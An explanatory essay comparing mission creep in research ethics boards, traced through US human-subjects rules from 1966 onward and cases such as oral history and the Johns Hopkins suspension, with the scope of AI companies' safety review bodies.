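# Mission creep in AI safety review bodies and lessons from research ethics boards

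## What research ethics boards and AI safety review bodies are, and what mission creep means

Mission creep occurs when what a review body examines or demands grows beyond its original purpose without a deliberate decision to change that purpose. For more than twenty years, critics have accused research ethics boards, the committees that vet research on people, of mission creep. Companies that build advanced AI models now run their own review committees, which assess a model's risks before staff or customers use it. The two are comparable because in both, a few people with limited hours must find the dangerous case among many harmless ones, which also take time to review.

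### Research ethics boards

In the United States, the committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB; other countries call it a research ethics board or research ethics committee. It must approve covered research on people before the research starts. The rules come from a federal regulation, the Common Rule, whose current text appears in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, but McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, counts it among the American texts that have shaped research ethics around the world.

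An IRB has at least five members. At least one must come from a scientific field and one from outside science, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can call in specialists on subjects its members do not know, but they cannot vote.

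The board can approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend or end an ongoing study if the researchers break the board's conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't overrule a refusal.

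The principles behind these rules come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the full text in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission cited abuses such as the Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers tracked untreated syphilis in disadvantaged rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available.

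The commission named three principles and tied each to a practical duty. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Researchers must therefore obtain informed consent, which means the subject has the relevant information, understands it and agrees freely. Beneficence means doing no harm and seeking the most benefit for the least harm, so the board has to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so researchers must not choose subjects merely because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate. HHS still describes the three principles as the basis of its regulations.

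Research ethics review centres on the person in the study. The Belmont Report also counted risks to families and society, but gave special weight to the immediate subject. The Common Rule is narrower and tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers, such as effects on public policy. So if an experiment were safe for its volunteers but produced a dangerous technique, later uses of that technique would fall outside the IRB's remit. The emphasis in AI review is nearly the reverse, because the people at risk from a model are mostly outsiders who never agreed to take part.

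Under the Common Rule, a study gets no review, quick review or full review, depending on its risk. Exempt research falls into listed categories, including many surveys and interviews, ordinary classroom research and taste tests of wholesome food. Most of the regulation does not apply to it, but a board still makes a limited check of some exempt studies, usually for privacy. Expedited review is for minor changes to approved projects and for studies on a list that HHS publishes, if they pose no more than minimal risk. The chair or one or more experienced members can carry it out without a meeting, and they have every power of the board except refusal. Everything else goes to the full board, where a majority of members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. The board then generally reviews the study again at least once a year.

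Minimal risk is the standard that separates quick review from full review. A study meets it when the harm or discomfort reviewers expect is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A questionnaire about how people travel to work is likely to cause boredom at worst, and it is exempt if the researcher records no names. A new drug might damage someone's liver, which is not a risk of daily life or routine check-ups, so a trial of the drug goes to the full board.

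The difficult cases fall in between. Suppose the questionnaire is about illegal drug use and the researcher does record names. A leak could lead to respondents being prosecuted or losing their jobs, and the study is exempt only if a board finds the privacy protections adequate. The definition of minimal risk also doesn't specify whose daily life is the standard, such as a soldier's or a schoolteacher's, so a cautious reviewer can nearly always think of a daily life that is safer than the study.

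### AI safety review bodies

An AI safety review body is a committee or office that assesses an AI model's risks and advises or decides on its use or release. There are four main kinds.

- An internal advisory group consists of company insiders who make recommendations to the leadership, like the Safety Advisory Group in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).
- A committee of the board of directors supervises the leadership's decisions, and some can hold up a release, a power that OpenAI (2025) ascribes to its own.
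- A research review committee examines projects and publications inside the company; DeepMind's played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*.
- An outside ethics board brings in people who do not work for the company, as the weapons maker Axon did until nine of its board's eleven members resigned in 2022 over a plan for taser-equipped drones in schools.

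Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as an IRB for safety and ethics in general, with a remit wider than protecting research subjects. But an AI company's review body can have less power than an IRB. An IRB's refusal binds the university, whereas OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory group's recommendations. Schuett and colleagues treat whether a board's decisions are binding as one of the main design choices a company faces.

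AI companies also do the kind of research that IRBs were made for. McKee found that roughly 9% of papers at two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 involved collecting data from people, and argued that the field needs clearer ethical guidelines for such work. Those guidelines would protect participants, while the bodies listed above review the model and what it might do once people use it.

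Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, for example to write the company's code or run its experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research in sealed-off test environments and external deployment to customers. A review body that examines only public releases will miss problems that arise at this stage.

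Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large economic loss, though laws and companies define it differently. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the level this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety work. The definition appears in the company's safety framework, the field's term for a published policy on which severe risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Companies now have legal duties in addition to these policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union, and kept the older framework as the foundation.

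### Mission creep, ethics creep and scope narrowing

"Mission creep" entered the debate about IRBs largely through the Illinois White Paper, published by Gunsalus and colleagues in 2005. The paper described it as three changes that happen together: boards handle a wider variety of cases, their workload grows, and their criteria become more ambiguous. The concern was safety as much as convenience. According to a summary of the paper in an article from SAFS, a Canadian society for academic freedom, creep diverts resources and so weakens protection for the people in the studies.

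No single item on that list is enough to establish mission creep. A hospital that runs twice as many drug trials as last year gives its IRB twice the work without changing the IRB's mission. Variety can increase because science grows. Ambiguity is perhaps the strongest sign of the three, because a board with vague criteria has no clear point at which to stop asking for more, but the criteria may have been vague since the board began.

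A year earlier, the sociologist Kevin Haggerty, then a member of a Canadian research ethics board, had given the phenomenon another name and analyzed it more usefully. *Ethics Creep* (Haggerty, 2004) describes a dual process: the system expands to cover new activities and institutions, and it regulates more intensively what it already covers. *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research* (Hammersley, 2010) calls these extension and intensification. Extension raises the number of cases, and intensification raises the hours each one takes. A committee can have just one of these problems, and fixing one may not help with the other.

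The labels are easy to misapply, as two of Hammersley's own examples show. He was criticising new rules from the UK's main funder of social science. The funder had closed a loophole that let researchers skip the ethics committee when they saw no significant ethical issue in their project. Hammersley called this intensification, but it is extension if one counts case by case, because projects that used to bypass the committee now go before it. He used "extension" for the demand that committees also judge whether a topic is worth studying and whether the research design will work. That is intensification, because a project already under review has more requirements to meet. His clearest example, which needs no correction, is that review used to end with approval but was to continue for the lifetime of the project under the new rules.

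A single study can be subject to both outward and inward creep. In an opinion piece for University Affairs' *Research ethics*, Canadian researchers recounted spending over five months and submitting nine applications, or twelve counting resubmissions, to get clearance to interview 15 to 20 adults on an uncontroversial subject. This account covers only one project and comes from researchers frustrated by the process. A broader 2023 UK study, *Research ethics and collaborative research in health and social care*, combined a literature review with a focus group and concluded that its findings corroborate both forms of ethics creep, outward into collaborative social research and inward on biomedical experiments. Such evidence is decent support for the claim that researchers experience creep, but it doesn't measure how much review has grown.

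Scope narrowing is the opposite process, in which a body stops reviewing certain risks or activities. It can be sensible. The revised Common Rule, which institutions had to follow from January 2019, lists oral history and journalism among the activities that do not count as research. Narrowing can also come from people who want fewer obstacles. Schuett and colleagues note that commercial pressure might lead AI companies to cut corners on safety, and they cite Google's announcement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

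A review body's scope can also grow without mission creep, as when people recognise a harm that the old rules missed and decide, for stated reasons, that the body should deal with it. *Beyond Research Ethics*, a 2019 article on brain research and computing, points to one such gap, which is that a focus on protecting the individual participant can hide bigger ethical issues. Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan (2018), in *In defence of governance*, defend ethics review of social research outright, arguing that research is part of human flourishing and that society ought to concern itself with its members' flourishing. Hammersley accepts close regulation of drug trials but holds that social research generally carries nothing like the same danger of serious harm. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since his case depends on how much harm interviews do and theirs does not. Anyone who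 accepts their premise will see reviewing social research as part of a committee's job, whereas Hammersley sees it as creep.

AI also has a possible example of expanding scope for stated reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable, and publicly announced that the company's safeguards would have to extend beyond its existing framework. It cited a recent security incident as part of the danger.

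The dispute over social research shows that the amount of work a body adds doesn't determine whether it is mission creep. A better test is whether the added work serves the body's purpose and whether someone with the authority to do so chose it. OpenAI's change passes both parts, at least by the company's own account. If an IRB gradually starts correcting the prose style of questionnaires, that is creep in the full sense, because it makes no subject safer and nobody decided that the board should do it. Work can also pass only one part of the test. A board may drift into work that turns out to protect people, in which case someone ought to adopt the work openly and pay for the hours. Or a university may knowingly give its board a task that protects nobody, which is bad policy rather than creep.

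The same test applies to narrowing, but a yes to the second part offers little reassurance in that case. A company can deliberately drop a risk from review to release a model sooner, and the fact that it did so deliberately doesn't help the people the review was meant to protect.

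## How human-subjects review spread to interviews, surveys and oral history

In the United States, review of interviews and surveys grew out of a series of government decisions between 1966 and 1995. Health officials made nearly all of them, mostly with medical experiments in mind. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag 2009) reconstructs the decisions from unpublished memos in the National Archives. Schrag, a historian, later extended the account to 2009 in the book *Ethical Imperialism*. He is a critic of the system, but he quotes the officials who wanted more review as well as those who wanted less. He concludes that officials did think about the social sciences, "just not very hard." The memos don't support the belief of some IRB defenders that the rules responded to scandals in social science as well as medicine, or the view of some critics that social science was included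 by accident.

### From medical experiments to all research on people

The Surgeon General, William Stewart, introduced the first requirement in February 1966, when he announced that the Public Health Service would fund research on people only if the researcher's colleagues had reviewed the plan beforehand. The concern was about medical research. Newspapers had reported that a federally funded cancer researcher had injected cancer cells into 22 hospital patients without explaining the experiment or asking for consent.

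For ten months it was unclear whether a sociologist with a questionnaire needed review too. Dael Wolfle, who had helped write the recommendation behind the policy, insisted in 1980 that nobody had meant to include surveys, but he wrote this during a fight over the rules, so it is weaker evidence than a memo from 1966 would be. James Shannon, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thought that a behavioral scientist asking insecure people about their sex lives caused more trouble than a doctor with a needle. NIH consulted social scientists that June. They granted that research like theirs could distress people or invade their privacy, but many feared that local committees would be overzealous and would not understand specialized fields. They also worried that a committee could become a rubber stamp and only appear to solve the problem.

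On December 12, 1966, the Public Health Service announced that review covered all research on people, including in the behavioral and social sciences. It promised that only the riskiest projects would need thorough scrutiny. In April 1971 its parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, extended the review requirement to all research it sponsored.

The next expansion followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study in July 1972. Congress considered giving control of human experiments to a new agency, and the department rushed out formal regulations to keep that control. The only nonmedical work the Senate had investigated was behavior modification, such as B. F. Skinner's research on rewards and conditioning, and senators were mainly concerned about the use of such methods in prisons and mental hospitals. Donald Chalkley, an NIH official, objected to one of the bills with an argument that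 critics of IRBs still make. He wrote that a system built for dangerous medical experiments would hamper low-risk research in psychology, sociology and education, and would "unnecessarily dilute the attention given to potentially serious issues in clinical investigation."

The department published its regulations on May 30, 1974. Weeks later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions with department grants to have review boards. The act covered "biomedical and behavioral research," while the regulations covered all department-funded research on human subjects. Ronald Lamont-Havers, who had chaired the department's study group, noticed the difference that September and assumed that the narrower wording applied, but the department did not correct the discrepancy. Decades later Schrag complained to the trade newsletter IRB Advisor, in *The Big Chill*, that nobody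 had ever defined "behavioral research."

The department had authority over its own grants and had said openly since 1966 that review covered social research. But its officials had spent little time finding out what social scientists did or whether their work needed committee review.

### Pattullo's argument and the 1981 exemptions

The National Research Act also set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. In 1976 the commission ordered a survey of 2,039 research projects. In three of them, a breach of confidentiality had harmed or embarrassed a subject. Four of the 729 behavioral projects reported harmful effects. The survey gave no sign of a serious problem with interviews. However, it covered institutions that already had boards, so it can't show how much harm the boards had prevented.

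The commission nevertheless recommended definitions that covered almost any conversation with a scholarly purpose. It defined research as a formal investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge," and a human subject as anyone from whom an investigator obtained data through interaction, or about whom the investigator obtained identifiable private information. The commission also wanted every institution with federal health funding to review all its research on people, whoever paid for it. Under these recommendations, a graduate student who asked living people questions for a thesis would need a board's approval.

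When officials tried to turn these recommendations into regulations in 1979, they disagreed. Peter Hamilton, the department's deputy general counsel, argued that most surveys were innocuous, and that making boards read all of them to find the harmful one would distract the boards from riskier research. Gerald Klerman, who headed the federal agency for mental health and drug abuse, replied that leaks about people's mental illness or childhood behavior could stigmatize them for life. He gave no example of a harmful study, although he reported that his agency's reviewers had found inadequate protections for confidentiality. But nobody in the department wanted boards to review surveys and interviews unrelated to health or crime, so the argument was largely about how to word the exceptions.

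Edward Pattullo, who directed Harvard's Center for the Behavioral Sciences and chaired its IRB, proposed a simpler rule. Research on legally competent people would need no prior review unless it deceived them, intruded on their persons, or withheld resources they needed or were used to. Under this rule, researchers could talk openly to consenting adults without a committee's approval.

Pattullo accepted that studies had left people bored, humiliated, doubting themselves or outraged, and he thought leaks had probably done worse, though he knew of no case. He argued that a free society has to accept this kind of harm from researchers, as it does from investigative reporters. An opponent therefore can't refute him just by citing a hurtful interview, and has to explain why a professor needs permission to ask a question that a journalist may ask freely. Charles McCarthy, the official in charge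 of the new rules, answered that people who take risks on their own initiative are in a different position from people who take them at the request of an investigator spending public money. That is a reasonable ground for reviewing government-funded research, but it gives no reason to review anything else.

Twelve scholarly and education associations had endorsed the formula by November 1979. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), campaigned alongside Pattullo. MIT's board had stopped one of Pool's colleagues from interviewing Boston activists who were breaking the law to fight school busing, because the interviews might be used against them. The risk was real, but Pool objected that the board had blocked research on an important public question to protect adults who could have refused to talk.

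The final regulations, which appeared on January 26, 1981, exempted survey and interview research unless three conditions all held:

- the records identified the subject;
- the answers, if they became known, could expose the subject to prosecution or a lawsuit, or damage their finances or employment;
- the questions dealt with sensitive aspects of the subject's own behavior, such as drug use or sex.

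The department also stopped requiring universities to review research it did not fund. Pattullo got much of the freedom he wanted, but the exemptions depended on what could happen if the answers leaked, whereas his formula depended on what the researcher did to the subject. A funded study that honestly asked named people about their drug use still needed board review, which Pattullo would not have required. An interviewer who deceived people but kept no names could be exempt, even though Pattullo's formula allowed boards to review the deception.

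McCarthy had told his superiors that the rules would deregulate about 80% of research. Schrag found no analysis to support that figure, and McCarthy admitted in 2004 that the rules had only looked less strict than the old ones. Still, the rules as written now required review for few social science projects. The American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart," and Pattullo wrote to thank McCarthy.

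### How the exemptions shrank

McCarthy's office began to undo the compromise within three months. Universities had to give the government a written assurance that they would protect research subjects, and his office circulated a model assurance that encouraged them to apply the federal standards to unfunded research as well. Pattullo estimated that most universities had signed such an assurance by 1985.

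The exemption itself changed next. In 1983 McCarthy became chair of a committee of federal employees assigned to write a common set of rules for the various agencies. The committee held no public hearings. Its 1986 draft removed the condition about sensitive behavior without explanation, and after a commenter asked for broader language, the committee added damage to "reputation" to the list of harms. Both changes took effect on June 18, 1991, as part of the Common Rule. As a result, a government-funded study in which named employees describe how their company is run, which was exempt in 1981, needed review in 1991. The questions don't concern sensitive behavior, such as the employee's own drinking or sex life, but a frank answer might get someone fired.

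The third change concerned who decides that a study is exempt. In 1979 the general counsel's office had meant to let researchers decide, since an official check might differ little from the review the exemption was supposed to remove. The published rules left the question open, and universities adopted different policies. In 1995 McCarthy's old office advised boards around the country that researchers should not have the authority to decide. Schrag found that the office had not asked for public comment or looked into the effect on social science.

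"Mission creep" describes these later steps better than it describes the 1966 expansion. The officials had the power to act, but each change looked minor, and nobody announced that the government had changed its position on interviews. Pool might have noticed, but he had died in 1984.

Practice on campus grew stricter during the 1990s. In *Ethnographers’ Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, Wynn (2011) recalls leaving Princeton's anthropology department for fieldwork in Egypt in the mid-1990s without going to a university committee, as was normal in the department at the time. When Wynn returned, students there were getting approval before they started.

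### Oral history

Oral historians record people's memories of past events and deposit the interviews in archives, usually under the speaker's name. The Common Rule exempted most of this work, because most people say nothing that could get them sued or fired. Shopes explains in *Oral History, Human Subjects, and Institutional Review Boards* how boards came to review it anyway. After the 1995 advice, historians had to submit their plans to a board just to confirm that they were exempt. In 1998 federal officials tried to lighten the burden by listing oral history among the methods that qualified for expedited review, but this made matters worse because a board must still review expedited research. Boards had also become more cautious after federal officials suspended research at several major institutions over violations in medical studies.

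Some boards asked for interview questions in advance, or told historians to keep their sources anonymous and destroy the recordings. These requirements might seem normal to a psychologist, but historians want to know who is speaking so that they can judge the testimony, and they keep recordings so that others can check their work.

In 2003 Shopes and Donald Ritchie, acting for the American Historical Association and the Oral History Association, seemed to have freed most oral history from board review. On September 22, Carome (2003), an associate director at the federal Office for Human Research Protections, endorsed their policy statement in a letter. He agreed that oral history interviewing, "in general," was not designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so it did not count as research under the regulations and did not need review. The statement's reasoning was that historians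 explain a particular past rather than look for laws that predict other cases, and that they choose people for their connection to an event instead of sampling a population. Carome added that a project that did meet the definition of research might also use oral history interviews, and would then need review unless it was exempt.

This was a fragile basis for an exclusion. Schrag points out that the commission had introduced the word "generalizable" mainly to distinguish medical research from the ordinary treatment of patients, and had not been thinking about historians. An official who interpreted the word differently could reach a different result.

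That happened within months. The American Historical Association, in *Questions Regarding the Policy Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2003), told historians that they could go ahead without consulting a board if they judged that their projects fell outside the definition. The board at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the federal office what the letter meant. The office replied that interviews meant to draw conclusions or inform policy were research, and so was building an archive for other researchers to use. Since oral historians routinely build archives, the reply reversed most of what the letter had granted. In January 2004 Carome reaffirmed the original statement by email. In November 2006, according to *OHRP and Oral History* (2006), an account by the moderator of a conference panel, he explained that oral history "in general" was not research in the same sense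 that drawing blood "in general" was not. Drawing blood is research when a scientist does it for a study, but not when a nurse does it for a routine test. The comparison is sensible, but it left each historian to argue with the local board about whether his or her own work was research.

Few universities changed their written policies. Rosenzweig (2006), a vice president of the American Historical Association, reported that its staff had checked the online policies of 152 research universities and 100 other institutions with history departments. Only 11 mentioned any of the federal statements on oral history. Posted policies don't show how a board behaves, but a historian would consult them first. Even a college that knew about the letter might do little to apply it. Goucher College cites the 2003 agreement on its *Oral History Projects* page, then tells anyone planning such a project to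 contact the board "nevertheless." Shopes found that most boards went on requiring review. The question stayed open until the revised Common Rule excluded oral history from its definition of research.

The Illinois White Paper describes a more extreme case, in which a board wanted to review a study of Ronald Reagan's archived speeches. Such a study falls outside the Common Rule's definition of research on human subjects, because it involves no contact with the speaker and a speech is hardly private information. The White Paper's other examples include disputes over an essay about a class and over campus surveys on drug use. Of these, review makes the most sense for the drug surveys, because a leaked answer could hurt a student.

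Ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods among them, told Wynn similar stories. One asked to take spoken consent from young migrant women in an East Asian country, where marginalized people often saw signing a contract as a first step toward being exploited. The board's chair insisted that the women had a right to a signed form. Another ethnographer, about to leave for a year of fieldwork, had to submit a list of interview questions and wondered whether to include asking what was for breakfast.

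These are anecdotes, and people pass on the outrageous ones. Wynn ran an online survey to find out how typical they were and received 315 responses, mostly from anthropologists. About three-quarters of those who answered said their committee had not recommended significant changes to their most recent project. Wynn recruited partly through acquaintances, and people with a grievance may have been keener to reply, which if anything would have made committees look worse. The anecdotes show that boards sometimes misjudged their remit badly, but they don't show that this was usual.

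### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Other countries also expanded review, partly under American influence. A country whose scientists worked with Americans had to adopt a similar system, according to Social Science Space's *Deregulating Social Science Research Ethics* (2015). Canada's federal research councils issued a joint policy on research involving humans in 1998, six years before Haggerty's article on ethics creep.

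In the United Kingdom, Hammersley traces the growth of ethics review to health research, for which the government published a governance framework in 2001. The country's main funder of social science then required every institution seeking its money to run a prescribed kind of ethics review. In 2010 it extended the rules to student projects, including those of undergraduates. British health researchers also had to go through a national system. In *Reconsidering ‘ethics’ and ‘quality’ in healthcare research*, Stevenson, Gibson and colleagues (2015) complain that its committees judged open-ended studies by standards meant for research that tests a hypothesis. A committee might want to know in advance what a researcher would ask and find, even though the study was meant to let the questions develop.

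The evidence for Australia is thinner. Wynn, who worked there, lists its human research ethics committees among the bodies whose scope had grown. Sixty-four of the survey's respondents were Australian. Most respondents overall had first obtained ethics approval within the previous fifteen years, but this is weak evidence that review spread rapidly, because about two-thirds of them had earned their highest degree since 2000 and could hardly have applied much earlier.

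### The case for reviewing social research

Defenders of review usually point to three studies, which Stevenson and colleagues list as the most cited. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram led volunteers to believe they were giving another person painful electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison, where some guards became abusive. Laud Humphreys observed men who met for sex in public restrooms, then misled the police to get the men's names from their license plates so he could interview them at home. If his records had leaked, the men could have lost their jobs or families.

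These are good reasons to review some social research, but they do little to justify reviewing ordinary interviews. Milgram and Humphreys both relied on deception, and Zimbardo's prisoners gave up much of their normal liberty, so Pattullo's formula would still have allowed review of all three studies. It is also unclear whether the scandals shaped the rules. McCarthy claimed in 1983 that the Humphreys case had concerned him, but Schrag found no mention of it in the memos McCarthy wrote while the regulations were being drafted.

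McCarthy also argued that there were few documented abuses in survey and interview research because review was working. This argument is harder to dismiss, since any safety measure that succeeds looks unnecessary afterwards. But in 1979 officials in his own department had found that most government surveys went ahead without board review, with no evidence of adverse consequences. That finding is probably the best evidence against him, although it is not conclusive. A National Academies report on social research observed that problems in the field generally drew less media attention than those in medical experiments, and a person whose secret leaks has good reason not to publicize it.

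Some professional bodies representing researchers under review changed their position on it. In 1977 an officer of the American Anthropological Association testified that IRBs were inappropriate for ethnography and that their medical model discouraged it without preventing harm. By 2004 the association was advising ethnographers to weigh the risks and benefits of their work with the board. Wynn showed both statements to the survey's respondents. Thirty percent agreed with the newer one, 12% agreed with the older one, and 54% placed themselves between the two.

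## Why review bodies widen their scope

The Illinois White Paper blamed mission creep mostly on the incentives boards face. Gunsalus, who chaired the group behind it, had been executive secretary of the University of Illinois IRB, and many of the other authors had served on that board. The causes the paper listed were fear of the one study that goes wrong, fear of lawsuits and federal shutdowns of research, vague definitions, promises to apply federal rules to research the government doesn't fund, extra duties, and rewards for good paperwork. Haggerty worried about the growth of a permanent staff. Psychologists later found that people stretch a category as clear examples of it become rare, which may be another cause.

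Much of this evidence is testimony from experienced people. IRB Advisor's *Mission Creep* (2006) reported that the paper's authors and two of its critics all wanted more research on how boards make decisions and whether they protect anyone. Without that research, nobody can say how much of the growth each cause explains.

### Unequal blame

A board is more likely to be blamed for approving a study that injures someone than for blocking or delaying a harmless one. After an injury, relatives, reporters and regulators will all ask who approved the study, whereas hardly anyone notices research that was blocked or delayed. The researcher may complain, but such complaints are common. Even Gunsalus, who took them seriously, told IRB Advisor that there is "a baseline" of people who think their work is too important for forms. A reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble therefore asks for one more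 safeguard whenever it might help. The White Paper argues that boards over-review 999 cases for fear of missing one problem.

Suppose that one study in a thousand would do harm, and that a review board could catch it with an extra round of questions that takes each researcher ten hours. Catching it would then take 10,000 hours of researchers' work. That is worthwhile if the study would have killed a volunteer but excessive if it would only have embarrassed one. The board doesn't do this work, so it has little reason to distinguish between the two cases. It also has no obvious place to stop, since some risk remains after the first extra round and a second might reduce it further. The main limit on how much it asks is its members' own time.

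Publicity makes the imbalance worse. After a volunteer died in a Johns Hopkins University study in 2001, Relias Media's *Public says no such thing as too much regulation* observed that high-profile mistakes stay in people's minds.

Reviewers at an AI company would also widen their scope if they were blamed for every incident and nobody tracked the harm caused by their delays. But commercial pressure often has the opposite effect, because everyone in the company can see that a product is late, especially if a rival releases one first, while a danger the reviewers missed may take years to appear. If reviewers are blamed more for delays than for missed dangers, the same desire to avoid blame leads them to narrow their scope.

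### Sanctions on the whole institution

In June 1998 the inspector general of HHS warned that "the effectiveness of IRBs is in jeopardy." Boards that had begun as a volunteer effort in the 1970s faced an overwhelming workload with few resources. The inspector general recommended better training, and more flexibility for boards in return for more accountability. When the inspector general checked again in April 2000, regulators had stepped up enforcement, but there had been little progress on the other recommendations, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001).

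The regulators' strongest sanction was to suspend a university's written assurance that it would follow the rules, which stops all the research that needs a board's approval. In May 1999 federal officials halted human research at Duke University Medical Center, and within a year they had halted some or all clinical research at seven other centers. At sanctioned institutions they found faults that included badly constituted boards, poor training, weak review of studies and poor consent procedures.

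The Johns Hopkins case began with an asthma study funded by the National Institutes of Health. Researchers had volunteers inhale hexamethonium, a lung irritant, to learn how healthy lungs cope with restricted airways. Doctors had once given the drug intravenously for high blood pressure, but it was not approved in 2001. *Hospital halts research after volunteer's death* (2001) reports that a university committee found that the lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had not applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use it in inhaled form. One volunteer, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old lab technician, soon developed a cough. She entered intensive care on May 9, five days after inhaling the drug, and died on June 2 (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2002).

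Another volunteer had reacted badly to the drug before Roche did. Federal officials wrote that the researchers gave the drug to more people before that volunteer's symptoms cleared up and before telling the review board, according to News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended*. The officials also wrote that Togias had failed to give the board critical information about the drug's risks, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Bren (2001) reported in the FDA's magazine that investigators also cited the university's IRBs for inadequately reviewing the study's design and failing to monitor the study after approving it.

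On July 19, 2001, the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all of Johns Hopkins University's federally funded research on people. The order covered 2,400 experiments with 15,000 patients and volunteers, PBS reported. It exempted the School of Public Health, the Homewood campus, and studies that patients depended on, such as treatments for fatal diseases. Hopkins took full responsibility for the death. It promised to create more IRBs, train their members and the researchers, and give volunteers a consent form listing every potential risk. Regulators approved the plan on July 23, ending the suspension after four days, according to PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001).

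None of the findings about Roche's death called for boards to review more kinds of research. The board reviewed the design of this study badly and then failed to follow it up. The sensible lesson was to spend more time on experimental drugs, if necessary by spending less on questionnaires. But an administrator at another university could conclude that one bad file can stop 2,400 projects, and that nobody knows in advance which file it will be. The safe decision is then to send everything to the board and have it ask more questions about each study. Gregory Miller, a psychologist who worked on the White Paper, told IRB Advisor that the authors "saw universities running scared because the feds were shutting down places."

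The shutdowns may explain why boards applied the rules more strictly around 2000, but they can't explain why interviews needed review in the first place, because officials' decisions to require it dated from 1966 to 1995. An AI company would feel similar pressure if a regulator could suspend all its models because of one badly reviewed release.

### Undefined terms, broad promises and added duties

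The White Paper argued that federal officials had poorly defined "research," "risk" and "harm." Boards had to define these terms themselves, sometimes without anyone who knew the field. A cautious board will review a project if it is unsure whether the project counts as research, and it will ask for protection against anything that might count as harm. Each decision may look reasonable, but the next board can treat it as a precedent.

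Boards can also misread a defined term. In the dispute over Ronald Reagan's taped speeches, the board wanted to review the study because Reagan was still alive when the researcher proposed it. Being alive is only one of the requirements in the Common Rule's definition of a human subject.

Jeffrey Cohen, a consultant to IRBs, defended a broad remit in IRB Advisor. He pointed out that boards must consider respect and justice as well as risk, so a low-risk study can still need review. The Belmont principles do include both, and this is a good reason to check a study that deceives people even if nobody is likely to get hurt. Cohen also argued that the harms of social research can be subtle and delayed. He may be right, but this argument sets no limit on what a board should review, because no evidence available before a study starts could rule out a subtle harm that appears years later. An AI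 company would have the same problem if its safety framework required reviewers to look for "significant risk" without giving a threshold or examples.

Universities also widened the scope of review by promising to apply the federal rules to all their research, whoever paid for it. Officials encouraged this with the model assurance they circulated in 1981. A single rule is easier to administer, and a volunteer in a privately funded drug trial deserves the same protection as one in a federal trial. But the promise also covered a student's unfunded interviews, and a mistake there could breach the university's agreement with the government that funded its laboratories. The White Paper described the commitment to review all human research as "untenable" and called for more flexible guidelines for unfunded work. Gunsalus expected the pressure to continue, because Congress would find it easy to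 bring all research under the federal rules after the next scandal. An AI company would create a similar problem by pledging to put every model, minor update and internal tool through the review it designed for its most powerful systems.

Boards acquired extra duties because they already saw every study. When a university or regulator wants someone to check researchers' financial conflicts of interest or review privacy, it is convenient to give the job to the board. For example, the federal health privacy rule that took effect in 2003 lets an IRB decide whether researchers may use medical records without patients' permission. Roehr, in *Institutional Review Boards in Crisis*, described mission creep as this kind of growth in duties without more money or any acknowledgment of the burden.

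It is harder to say whether a board should judge a study's scientific merit. A badly designed drug trial endangers volunteers for nothing, so checking the science is part of protecting them. At Hopkins, regulators faulted the board for not examining the design closely enough. The argument for checking is much weaker for an interview study, where a poor design mostly wastes an hour of somebody's time. Yet a board that learns to assess design because of drug trials may well start assessing it in every study.

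Some of these additions are not strictly mission creep, because someone with authority chose them, but they still take up the board's time. The same thing would happen at an AI company if the safety committee were the only body that saw every model before release, and the legal, privacy and marketing departments all added their own checks to its agenda.

### Paperwork and permanent staff

The White Paper reported that when federal auditors inspected IRBs, 28% of their citations were for poor or missing written procedures, 21% for poor minutes, 13% for meetings without a quorum, and 12% for poor review of the research itself. A board that wanted to avoid citations would thus have done better to improve its record-keeping than to spend more time reviewing a risky trial.

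The White Paper compared this to a problem that the management scholar Steven Kerr described in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. An organization hopes for something that is hard to observe but rewards something that is easy to count, and it gets what it rewards. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. In Kerr's account, people need not be foolish or lazy for this to happen, since they are responding sensibly to what their superiors reward. Regulators similarly hope that boards will think hard about ethics, but they can penalize a board more easily for missing minutes. According to Gunsalus, boards should be asking, "Yes, we have pristine files, do we have ethical research?"

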